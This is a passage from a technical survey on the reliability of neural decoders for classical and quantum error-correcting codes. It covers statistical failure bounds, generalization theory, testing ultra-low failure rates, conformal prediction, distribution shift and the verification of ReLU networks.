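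In a simulated optical link over 640 km of fibre, the parallel decoder reduced an incoming bit error rate of 1.2% to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. A decoder with a single trained weight reached 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, and untrained min-sum reached 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. Such links may need an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, far below the lowest rate measured in the simulation. Tasdighi and Yousefi note that weighted belief propagation generalises poorly at very low error rates because long codes require too many training examples, and they consider it impractical for most real applications so far.

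### Transformer decoders

Other designs start from a general-purpose network. The Error Correction Code Transformer, which Yoni Choukroun and Lior Wolf published in 2022, uses the architecture behind language models. Yuan, Scheepers and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Performance of Machine Learning Based Error Correcting Decoders*, illustrate it on a version of the Hamming code with the bits in a different order. The sender transmits −1 for a 0 and +1 for a 1, and the codeword is 0100110. The receiver measures

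−0.75, 0.98, −0.31, 0.18, 3.08, 1.08, −1.23

Taking the signs of the seven values gives 0101110, in which the fourth bit is wrong, and all three parity checks fail. The network receives the sizes of the values, which show how reliable each bit is, and the results of the three checks, but not the signs themselves. Attention layers combine these ten numbers, and a mask restricts which of them can influence one another. For each position, the network estimates the factor by which noise multiplied the transmitted symbol. Only the fourth estimate is negative here, so the decoder correctly flips the fourth bit. CrossMPT, a later design, processes the sizes and the checks in two separate streams that repeatedly exchange information, somewhat like bits and checks in belief propagation.

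This choice of input gives the same symmetry as before, for a simpler reason. On a symmetric channel, neither the sizes nor the failed checks depend on the codeword, so even a badly trained network has the same error rate for every codeword. But the network decodes each bit separately, so its output may not be a codeword, though the parity checks detect this when it happens.

Yuan and colleagues compared both transformers with ordered statistics decoding, a conventional method from the 1990s. It takes just enough of the most reliable received bits to determine a codeword, computes that codeword, and then tries again with each of those bits flipped in turn. On BCH codes of length 31 and 63, this was more accurate than both transformers, which had about 1.2 million trained weights. On a code of length 127, the transformers did worse than a bounded-distance decoder that ignores all reliability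 information, and ordered statistics decoding was about 2 decibels better, meaning it needed roughly 37% less signal power. The group trained the transformers itself, and larger or longer-trained ones might do better. Yuan and colleagues also left a precise comparison of the computation required to future work, so these results don't compare the decoders' accuracy for equal amounts of computation.

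### Networks that provably decode optimally

Yuan and colleagues also proved that some networks perform exact maximum-likelihood decoding without training. With Gaussian noise, the most likely codeword is the one whose transmitted signal s is closest to the received values r. The squared distance is |r|² − 2r·s + |s|², and only the middle term varies between codewords, so the closest signal is the one with the largest r·s. To find it, the decoder adds up the received values at the positions where each codeword has a 1 and chooses the codeword with the largest sum.

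A network with no hidden layer can do this. It has one input for each received value and one output for each codeword. An input connects to an output, with weight 1, only if the codeword has a 1 in that position, so each output is the sum of the received values in those positions. For the Hamming code, the network has 16 outputs and 56 connections, compared with 161 connections in an earlier trained network that matched optimal decoding in simulation. A second construction makes the best decision about each message bit separately. It uses the known noise strength to turn the sums into codeword probabilities, then adds the probabilities of all the codewords in which that bit is 1.

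Every theorem about maximum-likelihood decoding applies to these networks, including the union bound on the failure probability. If the inputs are plain bits written as ±1, the first network also corrects every pattern of up to t bit flips. However, the networks need one unit per codeword, so the BCH (63,45) code would require 3.5 × 10¹³ units. *On the Optimality of Single-label and Multi-label Neural Network Decoders* (2025) describes such architectures as drawings of maximum-likelihood decoding rather than real neural networks. It also reports that previously proposed trained networks already fail to compete with conventional decoders at length 31. The theorem provides no guarantee for a smaller network with trained weights.

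A network can also learn the encoder, usually together with the decoder, but then no algebraic construction supplies a minimum distance. If the encoder outputs real numbers, the relevant distance is Euclidean, and a decoder that picks the nearest codeword corrects any noise vector shorter than half the smallest distance between two codewords. With 16 message bits, a computer can find this distance by comparing about two billion pairs. With 64 message bits there are 1.7 × 10³⁸ pairs, too many to compare. In a linear code, comparing every codeword with zero is enough, but a learned encoder is generally not linear. Even if the distance were known, it would not guarantee that a learned decoder corrects this noise, because the decoder may not pick the nearest codeword.

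### Neural decoders for quantum codes

Neural decoders have done much better against conventional ones in quantum error correction. The network only has to predict, for each logical observable, whether the physical errors together flipped it. Standard matching also leaves room for improvement because it treats X and Z errors separately.

*A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's AlphaQubit 2. Its transformer layers combine information across the qubit grid at one moment, and its recurrent layers carry information forward in time. The team trained it on billions of simulated examples, starting with small codes and moving to larger ones. On the distance-23 surface code, at a simulated noise strength of 0.15%, two combined networks had a logical error rate of 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per cycle. This was close to the rate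 for Libra, a slower and nearly optimal conventional decoder, and much lower than the rate for matching.

The figure is based on few failures. Senior and colleagues list 2.5 billion test runs of 120 cycles at this distance, which implies about 22 failures, although one caption mentions up to 25 billion runs. A standard calculation from 22 failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. This is a good statistical guarantee, but only for the simulator's noise. Senior and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates large quantum computations require, 10⁻¹² and below, are hard to evaluate reliably.

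They also tested the decoder on recorded data from Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, for surface codes up to distance 7. After further training on data from the chip, it made fewer errors than Libra. Training on real measurements can help because physical noise contains correlations that the usual models leave out. For the same reason, there is no exact channel model for calculating the failure probability.

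Quantum LDPC codes protect more logical qubits with the same hardware but are harder to decode. The Gross code, for instance, stores 12 logical qubits in 144 physical ones at distance 12. Matching does not directly apply, because a single error can trigger more than two checks. A common alternative, BP-OSD, runs belief propagation and then a quantum version of ordered statistics decoding. In *Machine Learning Decoding of Circuit-Level Noise for Bivariate Bicycle Codes*, Blue, Avlani and colleagues trained a transformer-based decoder for a smaller code in the same family, with 72 physical qubits. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, its logical error rate was almost five times lower than BP-OSD's, but about five times higher than that of a decoder that finds the most likely error. On the Gross code, its error rates were worse.

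*Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results on the Gross code with a convolutional network called Cascade. The code's checks look the same everywhere on its lattice, so Cascade can use one set of learned rules at every location. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, its logical error rate was near 10⁻¹⁰, about 4,000 times lower than that of BP-OSD and 17 times lower than that of Relay, an improved form of belief propagation. Cascade was about as accurate as Tesseract, a search-based decoder that is too slow for real-time use. Speeds are harder to compare, because Cascade ran on a modern graphics processor and the conventional decoders ran on a single processor thread. Accuracy also depended on the network's size, and in a separate test on the surface code, small versions did worse than plain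 matching.

### Guaranteed running time

Neural decoders have one worst-case guarantee that many conventional decoders lack. A fixed network performs the same number of operations for every input. Matching takes longer when there are more errors, and can occasionally take an extremely long time. If decoding falls behind the quantum computer, unprocessed measurements pile up and error correction fails. Blue and colleagues found that their network was ten times faster than the slowest BP-OSD runs.

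A decoder that performs a fixed number of operations has a fixed delay only on suitable hardware. A compact version of AlphaQubit 2 takes less than a microsecond per cycle up to distance 11, but Senior and colleagues saw a few long delays, which they attributed to processor scheduling. At distance 11, the compact version's logical error rate was 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the full version.

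Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder*, avoided the scheduling problem by running a small recurrent network on a programmable chip (an FPGA), with weights rounded to 6-bit integers. The network decodes in exactly 124 nanoseconds, and the whole loop from measurement to correction takes 550 nanoseconds, within a cycle of 1,250 nanoseconds. On a real distance-3 surface code, the logical error rate was 6.9% per round, compared with 7.2% for matching run afterwards on the recorded data. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points, so the experiment shows similar accuracy rather than an improvement. Both error rates are far too high for useful computation.

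### Thresholds from simulated curves

Researchers usually estimate a neural decoder's threshold from simulations. They plot the logical error rate against the physical error rate for several code distances, and the curves cross near the threshold. Fowler's proof for matching does not carry over to neural decoders, because it relies on the decoder choosing a matching of minimum weight. A threshold also concerns codes of unlimited size. Nothing has been proved about how a network trained up to distance 23 behaves at distance 31, and a network newly trained for distance 31 would be a different decoder.

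Gu and colleagues report a related quantity, the factor by which the logical error rate falls each time the distance increases by two. In simulations of the surface code from distance 7 to 19 with 0.2% physical noise, the fitted factor was 5.0 for plain matching, 7.8 for matching that accounts for correlations, 8.4 for Cascade and 9.1 for Tesseract. A factor of 8.4 allows a logical error rate of 10⁻⁹ at distance 15 instead of 19, which saves about 40% of the physical qubits. The saving at larger distances is an extrapolation, and such extrapolations can fail. On the colour code, AlphaQubit 2's accuracy followed the expected trend up to distance 23 but fell short of it at distance 27, where training was harder.

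Extrapolating the logical error rate from moderate to very low noise can predict far too few failures. Gu and colleagues write this rate as a sum of terms N(w) · p^w, where N(w) is the number of minimal sets of w faults that make the decoder fail. On the Gross code, few of these sets are small and very many are large. At moderate noise, the large sets dominate and the error rate falls roughly as p¹¹, so halving p divides it by about 2,000. At very low noise, the small sets dominate and it falls roughly as p^6.4, so halving p divides it by only about 80.

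### Changed noise and rare error patterns

Several groups have tested neural decoders on noise outside the training data. AlphaQubit 2 worked well over a sixteen-fold range of noise strengths that extended beyond its training range. A network from the same team, trained on at most 168 cycles, ran for a million cycles with a stable error rate per cycle, apart from a small loss at distances 19 and 23. Gu and colleagues trained Cascade at one high noise level, and it remained accurate as the logical error rate fell by seven orders of magnitude. Its confidence estimates also stayed accurate, so a machine can use them to discard doubtful results.

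These tests mostly changed the amount or duration of the noise, not its structure. Yang and colleagues came closer to a structural change by deliberately adding errors to one qubit, and their network still performed about as well as matching. For qubit loss, a different kind of noise, *Neural Network Decoders For Qubit Loss* (2026) presents a network with 30 million weights for the Gross code and reports an advantage over a decoder built on Relay. For classical codes, Tasdighi and Yousefi warn that neural decoders often need retraining when the channel changes, a problem their method does not address.

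Small error patterns test the classical guarantee most directly. Gu and colleagues point out that matching provably corrects all errors up to about half the code distance, while a neural decoder could consistently get some small pattern wrong. That would create an error floor, as trapping sets do in belief propagation. They found no floor for Cascade down to a logical error rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and they consider this strong evidence that it does not consistently fail on any small pattern.

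Simulation gives strong evidence about a decoder's average failure rate and about common fault patterns, but weaker evidence that it corrects every small pattern. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, a particular set of four faults occurs with probability at most about 10⁻¹². A code of distance 12 should be able to correct four faults, but Cascade could fail on that set every time without visibly changing a measured failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰.

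For the smallest codes, engineers could check every fault pattern the code must correct. A distance-3 code only has to correct single faults, and a computer can list all of these over a few rounds and run each through the integer network on Yang and colleagues' chip. A distance-23 code should correct any 11 errors, which leaves too many patterns to check. Its 529 data qubits alone contain about 2 × 10²² different sets of 11, before counting error types or faults in repeated measurements.

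## Bounding the failure rate from samples

A tester who cannot prove anything about a network's weights can still run the network on many inputs and count its failures. The count gives a statistical guarantee, and the calculation is the same for a neural decoder, a car or a conventional program, as long as the component stays fixed during the test.

### Tests on fresh samples

The standard calculation dates from a 1934 paper by Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson. Suppose a component fails k times in M independent trials. The upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is the failure probability u at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

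Σ_{j ≤ k} C(M, j) · u^j · (1 − u)^(M − j) = δ

Here C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of M. If the true failure probability were above u, the probability of k or fewer failures would be less than δ. The bound is therefore false in at most a fraction δ of tests.

With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − u)^M = δ. Showing with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most ε then takes about ln(1/δ)/ε trials. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the tester needs 300,000 trials for a rate of 10⁻⁵ and 3 billion for 10⁻⁹. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of trials by only 4.6. The test can also allow a few failures. At 95% confidence, it needs about 4.7/ε trials with one failure and 17/ε with ten.

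A simulated channel can generate trials on demand. At a million blocks per second, the 3 billion trials needed for a bound of 10⁻⁹ take 50 minutes. A bound of 10⁻¹² takes 35 days and a bound of 10⁻¹⁵ takes 95 years, so even simulation becomes impractical for small enough bounds. Road and flight trials accumulate only as fast as people drive or fly, and successive camera images are so similar that a million of them amount to far fewer than a million independent trials.

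The developers must also choose the network before they look at the test results. If they test 20 networks on the same samples and keep the one with the fewest failures, its low count may be due to luck. The union bound lets them correct for this by computing each of the 20 bounds with δ/20 instead of δ. When there are no failures, this only doubles the number of trials needed.

### A neural polar decoder with a statistical guarantee

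Zhu and colleagues apply this kind of test to polar codes. Their decoder has a separate network for each message bit, which receives the channel values and the bits decided so far. As with classical successive cancellation, a block can fail only if some network would err even when given the true earlier bits. The converse also holds, because if a network would err when given the true earlier bits, the decoder either makes a mistake before reaching that network or gives it those bits and gets the wrong decision.

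A block therefore fails exactly when at least one network makes an error when given the true earlier bits. This holds for any deterministic networks with no other memory of earlier decisions, however badly trained. In a test on 200,000 blocks of an 8-bit code, decoding with the true earlier bits and real decoding failed on exactly the same blocks. The bit error rates differed (0.0011 with true earlier bits and 0.0017 in real decoding) because one early mistake can cause several later ones.

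The main guarantee bounds the excess block error rate, which is the neural decoder's block error rate minus that of the classical decoder. The tester runs both decoders on the same noisy blocks and counts the blocks on which only the neural decoder fails and those on which only the classical one fails. An upper Clopper-Pearson bound on the rate of neural-only failures, minus a lower bound on the rate of classical-only failures, gives an upper bound on the excess.

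Testing both decoders on the same blocks helps most when both fail often. Zhu and colleagues tested a code that carries 64 message bits in each 128-bit block, on a channel where the signal fades at random from block to block. In 50,000 blocks, the neural decoder failed 13,268 times and the classical decoder 13,263 times. The paired bound on the neural decoder's excess failure rate was 0.00125, whereas separate bounds on the two rates would leave an uncertainty of about 0.01. On a channel with steady Gaussian noise, the neural decoder failed 109 times and the classical decoder 104 times, and the bound was 0.00048. Because the classical decoder's failure rate there was only 0.0021, the neural decoder could still fail up to 23% more often within that bound. No test of 50,000 blocks can prove a failure rate below 0.00006 at 95% confidence, even if it finds no failures.

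The same samples can cover many decoders at once. Engineers can save memory by rounding the weights of each of the 64 networks to fewer bits. Zhu and colleagues allowed three precisions for 41 of the networks and two for the other 23, which makes about 3 × 10²⁶ possible decoders. They count a block as a failure of the whole family if the classical decoder succeeds and any version of any network errs when given the true earlier bits. This count includes every block that the classical decoder gets right and that the combination an engineer later picks gets wrong. The bounds were 0.00056 for Gaussian noise and 0.0018 for fading, and the computation took 23 minutes. When the family also included 2-bit versions, the bounds rose to 0.97 and 0.70, because the count includes the failures of even the worst version.

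Bounds based on less direct evidence were much looser. One such bound derives the failure rate from the loss that the network is trained to minimise, such as the mean squared error. For the 8-bit code, fresh samples showed that the mean squared error was at most 0.024, which by a standard inequality implies a bit error rate at most 0.154 above the optimum. A refined argument that also used the distribution of optimal confidence levels lowered this bound to 0.024. Measuring how much the network's actual decisions raised the bit error rate gave a bound of 0.00066.

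Zhu and colleagues can also bound the harm from a future change to the weights without running the changed network. A decision flips only if the network's output moves by more than its distance from zero. A limit on the average squared movement, combined with the measured distances, therefore limits how often decisions flip. When they rounded the 8-bit code's networks to 16-bit weights, this argument gave a bound of 0.0032 on the excess block error rate, while counting errors directly gave 0.0013. The first bound is nearly as large as the network's total block error rate of 0.0034.

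### Bounds from the training data

Developers can't train on the samples they keep for testing, so a bound computed from the training data alone would be useful when data are scarce. The Clopper-Pearson calculation fails here because training selected the network for doing well on those samples. A valid bound has to hold for every network that training could have selected.

If training picks from a finite list of N decoders, the union bound implies that, with confidence 1 − δ, no decoder's true error rate exceeds its error rate on m training samples by more than √(ln(N/δ)/(2m)). Real-valued weights can take infinitely many values, but tiny changes to them barely change the output. A finite collection of networks can therefore approximate all of them, and its size, the covering number, takes the place of N.

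Adiga, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Belief Propagation Decoders*, carried out this argument for belief propagation with trained weights. Let the code have length n with every bit in d checks, and let the decoder run T iterations. Assume that no weight exceeds w in size, that no input log-likelihood ratio exceeds b, and that the m training samples are independent. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true bit error rate exceeds the training bit error rate by at most

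4/m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) + 12 · √[(nd²T + 1)(T + 1)/m · ln(8wdb√(mn))]

This difference is the generalization gap. The decoder passes messages only between bits and their own checks, so most entries of its weight matrices are zero, and the covering number in the proof is much smaller than it would be for a fully connected network.

The bound is nevertheless vacuous at realistic sizes. Adiga and colleagues plot it for n = 100, d = 10, T = 10 and a million samples. With w = 1 and b = 10, the last term is about 50, although a bit error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 1 would take about 3 × 10⁹ samples, and reducing it to 10⁻⁶ would take about 5 × 10²¹. The term is needed because the error rate is measured on the same data used to train the decoder. With a fixed decoder and a million fresh test samples, the middle term alone would bound the gap, and it is 0.0012 at 95% confidence.

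The theorem is more useful for showing how the gap scales. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to the number of iterations, the number of checks per bit, and the square root of the code length, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. A designer who doubles the number of iterations can therefore expect to need about four times as much data to keep the same gap.

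In the group's experiments, the measured gap followed some of these trends. For codes of length 155 and 310, it was largest with 1,000 training samples and generally fell as that number rose to 10,000. It grew roughly linearly as the iterations went from 2 to 10. It also grew with code length, but the shorter codes were made by deleting columns from a longer code's parity-check matrix, so the rate changed along with the length. As the noise increased, the gap first rose and then fell. Under very heavy noise the decoder does badly on both training and test data, so a small gap does not imply a good decoder.

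Another family of bounds, called PAC-Bayes, replaces the covering number with a measure of how far training moved the weights. The developer chooses a probability distribution P over weights, the prior, before seeing the data. Training then produces another distribution Q, the posterior, typically a cloud around the trained weights. For a network with weights drawn at random from Q, the average gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

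√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln√m + ln(2/δ))/(2m)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero if training changed nothing and grows as Q moves away from P. If both are Gaussian with the same standard deviation and training shifted the mean of each of 10,000 weights by one standard deviation, the divergence is 5,000. With a million samples, the bound on the gap is then 0.05. A network that still works when noise is added to its weights can use Gaussians with a large standard deviation, which makes the divergence small.

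Adiga and colleagues note that PAC-Bayes priors chosen without the data often lead to a large divergence and a vacuous bound. But PAC-Bayes bounds can be informative. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved that small networks trained to sort handwritten digits into two groups had error rates of at most around 20%, when the measured rate was around 3%. This was an advance for generalization theory, but the bound is still far above the failure rates that codes achieve.

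When a component passes m trials without a failure, the outcomes alone cannot show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is much below 3/m, because a component with a failure rate of 3/m has about a 5% chance of passing all m trials. To prove a lower rate from the same trials, a tester needs other information about the component.

### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among engineers of safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at the same time.

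Accelerated testing helps only some systems. The number of inputs matters more than the number of hours, so a system that receives one input a day is much easier to test than one that receives ten a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years for the slow system and 1.14 million years for the fast one. The faster input rate is typical of flight control, where the failure probability per input would have to be 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

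For small networks, better hardware has since weakened this part of the argument. A thousand processors that each test a million inputs per second could run the required 10¹⁵ trials in under two weeks. But testers would still have to generate inputs with the same probabilities as in real flights and determine whether each output was right.

Another approach is to extrapolate the failure rate from the bugs found so far. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even less reliable for neural networks, since retraining after a failure can change every weight and create new failures on other inputs.

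Majority voting among redundant programs can greatly reduce the failure rate if the programs fail independently, just as a repetition code relies on independent bit flips. If three programs each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, the majority vote fails on about 3 inputs in 10¹². But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) attributes this to some inputs being harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Networks trained on the same data have at least as much in common as separately written programs.

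Testers cannot confirm independence either. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually failed together once in 10⁷ hours, the system would be a thousand times less reliable than that, but a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures.

Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should give the program a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours, which is an even chance when t = t₀. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours of testing before giving the program an even chance of surviving another billion.

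A shorter test is enough only if the observer already has strong grounds for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such grounds and found most weak. For example, if a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should still give the next system a one-in-twelve chance of being unsuccessful. Formal proofs can contain errors, and they cover only a description of the system. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

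Later opinion is less uniform. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at the strictest safety level, while another part recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

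The problem is milder for self-driving cars, because matching human drivers is a less extreme target. In a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A fleet of 5,000 cars could finish the shorter test in three months, but the result would apply only as long as the software stayed unchanged.

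Error-correcting codes avoid the problem because their designers can prove which errors they correct. The BCH (63,45) code, for example, corrects every pattern of up to three flips in a 63-bit block. Suppose an engineer sends a million bits through a channel and finds 1,000 flips. If the flips are independent, the flip probability is below about 0.00105 with 95% confidence, and the binomial formula then gives a block failure probability of at most 7 × 10⁻⁷. The same million bits make up about 16,000 blocks, and counting failures among them could not prove a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is a few hundred times higher. The same formula applies to a learned decoder only if somebody has shown that it also corrects every pattern of up to three flips.

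### Importance sampling

The error-floor simulations for LDPC codes use importance sampling, which needs far fewer trials than plain simulation but requires a known probability distribution for the inputs. Testers draw inputs from a different distribution, under which failures are common. If an input has probability p(x) under the real distribution and q(x) under the test distribution, a failure on that input counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average count per trial equals the true failure rate in expectation, as long as the test distribution can produce every failure that the real one can.

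For the BCH code with a bounded-distance decoder and p = 0.001, the failure rate is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and plain simulation would need about 18 billion blocks to estimate it to within 1%. If the tester flips each bit with probability 0.06 instead, more than half of the blocks fail. The tester corrects for the higher flip rate by giving each failure with exactly four flips a weight of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, and failures with more flips much smaller weights. This method needs about 40,000 blocks for the same precision.

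The test can underestimate the failure rate if the decoder fails where the tester didn't expect it to. Suppose a learned decoder behaves like the bounded-distance decoder except that it also fails on one particular pattern of two flips. This pattern has probability 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the real channel, which raises the true failure rate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. In a test of 10,000 blocks with the increased noise, there is a 44% chance that the pattern never appears. The tester then reports a failure rate of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of only 2%, and can't detect the mistake from the sample.

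For this short code, testing every pattern of up to three flips ensures that a small sample cannot hide a large error, because any remaining failure involves at least four flips and has a tiny weight. Such exhaustive testing is impossible for longer codes, and for traffic or weather, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the tester guesses where the failures are.

### Conformal prediction

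Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and co-workers developed from the late 1990s, makes a network return a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This differs from bounding how often the network's single answer is wrong. The guarantee holds for any kind of network, even a badly trained one, although bad training makes the sets large.

The method needs a score that is high when an answer fits an input badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the answer. The engineer computes this score for the correct answer to each of n calibration examples not used in training. To miss the correct answer at most a fraction α of the time, she sets the threshold at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. For each new input, the method returns the set of all answers whose scores do not exceed the threshold.

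Suppose a decoder chooses among four possible messages, n is 19 and α is 0.1. The threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every message to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.3. For a received word with probabilities 0.55, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two messages, and the receiver might ask the sender to repeat the block. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the set contains only the first message.

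If the 19 calibration examples and the new one come from the same distribution and their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The right answer is in the set if the new score is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%, since ties can only increase it. The proof requires no knowledge of the distribution.

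This probability, called coverage, is an average over inputs. If the channel is clear for 90% of the blocks and badly faded for the rest, a method that always succeeds on clear blocks and always fails on faded ones has exactly 90% coverage. Calibrating separately for clear and faded blocks gives a guarantee for each group but requires enough examples of both. Theorists have proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee coverage at each individual input in a continuous range and still return usefully small sets.

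The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 19 examples, there is an 8% chance of drawing a set for which the actual coverage is below 80%. Larger calibration sets reduce this risk. Conformal prediction is also subject to the limit on rare failures. If n is smaller than 1/α − 1, the formula requires a score beyond the largest one available, so the prediction set has to contain every possible answer. For α = 10⁻⁹, the engineer would need a billion calibration examples to avoid this.

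### When the inputs change

Distribution shift can invalidate all these guarantees. One measure of its size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Failure is an event, so if the distance is Δ, the failure rate can rise by at most Δ.

When the inputs change, a component's failure rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. Suppose a component has a proven failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and one input in 10,000 is now of a new kind on which it always fails. The distance is 10⁻⁴, and the failure rate rises to about 10⁻⁴, a hundred thousand times higher than before. Most engineers would call a change in one input out of 10,000 negligible, and a tester would need about 30,000 inputs from the new distribution to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Ruling out a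 change of 10⁻⁹ by observation takes about 3 billion inputs, as many as the original test.

Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty for ordinary programs. The reliability of an operating system varies greatly from site to site, and they knew of no measure of environmental stress that would let a tester apply results from one site to another.

A limit on how much more likely any input becomes is far more useful than a limit on total variation. If no input becomes more than twice as likely, the failure rate at most doubles, from 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁹. But no such limit covers new kinds of input, because their probability was zero before. Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee by testing on several channels. Their bounds on the excess block error rate were 0.00048 for steady noise and 0.00125 for fading, so the bound for any fixed mixture of the two channels is the corresponding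 weighted average, which is at most 0.00125. Other channels, such as one with bursts of interference, would require a new test.

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues similarly adapted conformal prediction by weighting the calibration examples when the input distribution changes by a known ratio and the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. In 2023, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues bounded the loss of coverage when the change is unknown. For independent examples, the loss is at most twice the average total variation distance between the calibration examples and the new one. If that average is 0.01, a 90% guarantee falls to 88%, which may be acceptable, but a 99.9999999% guarantee falls to about 98%.

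A 2021 method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès makes no assumption about the distribution. It makes the next prediction sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. With a target of 10% misses and a typical step size of 0.01, the share of misses over 10,000 predictions is certain to be within about 0.9 percentage points of the target, however the inputs change. The method must be given the right answer after every prediction, and the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so many misses can still occur close together.

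For a code, much of the guarantee again comes from the channel model. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.0011, the distribution of the noise on a 63-bit block changes by a total variation distance of about 0.006. From that distance alone, an engineer could conclude only that the BCH code's failure rate is now at most about 0.006. But if the engineer knows that the noise has kept its form and only p has changed, the binomial formula gives a failure rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, about seven thousand times lower.

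## Proving a property for every input in a region

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or find a counterexample, even when the specification covers infinitely many inputs. A proof rules out failures on all of those inputs, including rare ones that a test on samples could miss. A typical robustness specification covers every image that differs from one photograph by at most two of 255 brightness steps in each pixel, and requires that the right class get the highest score.

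A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier also proves or disproves every property if it has enough time, while an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown".

### Reluplex and the hardness of verification

Each ReLU unit either outputs zero (off) or passes its input on unchanged (on). For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a counterexample exists with that pattern. But a network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one at a time.

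Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and co-authors published Reluplex in 2017 to avoid most of these cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex gives every ReLU unit separate variables for its input and output, and at first ignores the relation between them. When simplex finds a solution, Reluplex looks for a unit whose output doesn't match its input, changes one of the two values and continues. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when these repairs keep failing. If no case has a solution, there is no counterexample.

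The same paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof of hardness encodes any 3-SAT problem as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The unit max(0, b − a − c) then outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable compute max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms can reach zero exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays above zero could also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

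Like the hardness of maximum-likelihood decoding, this is a worst-case result. It does not imply that a particular trained network will be hard to verify.

### Bounds that pass through the network

Most current tools begin with loose bounds that take little compute. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least compute, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. For a unit that computes z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, the upper bound of z uses the upper bound of xᵢ where wᵢ is positive and the lower bound where wᵢ is negative. The lower bound of z does the opposite. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

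Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

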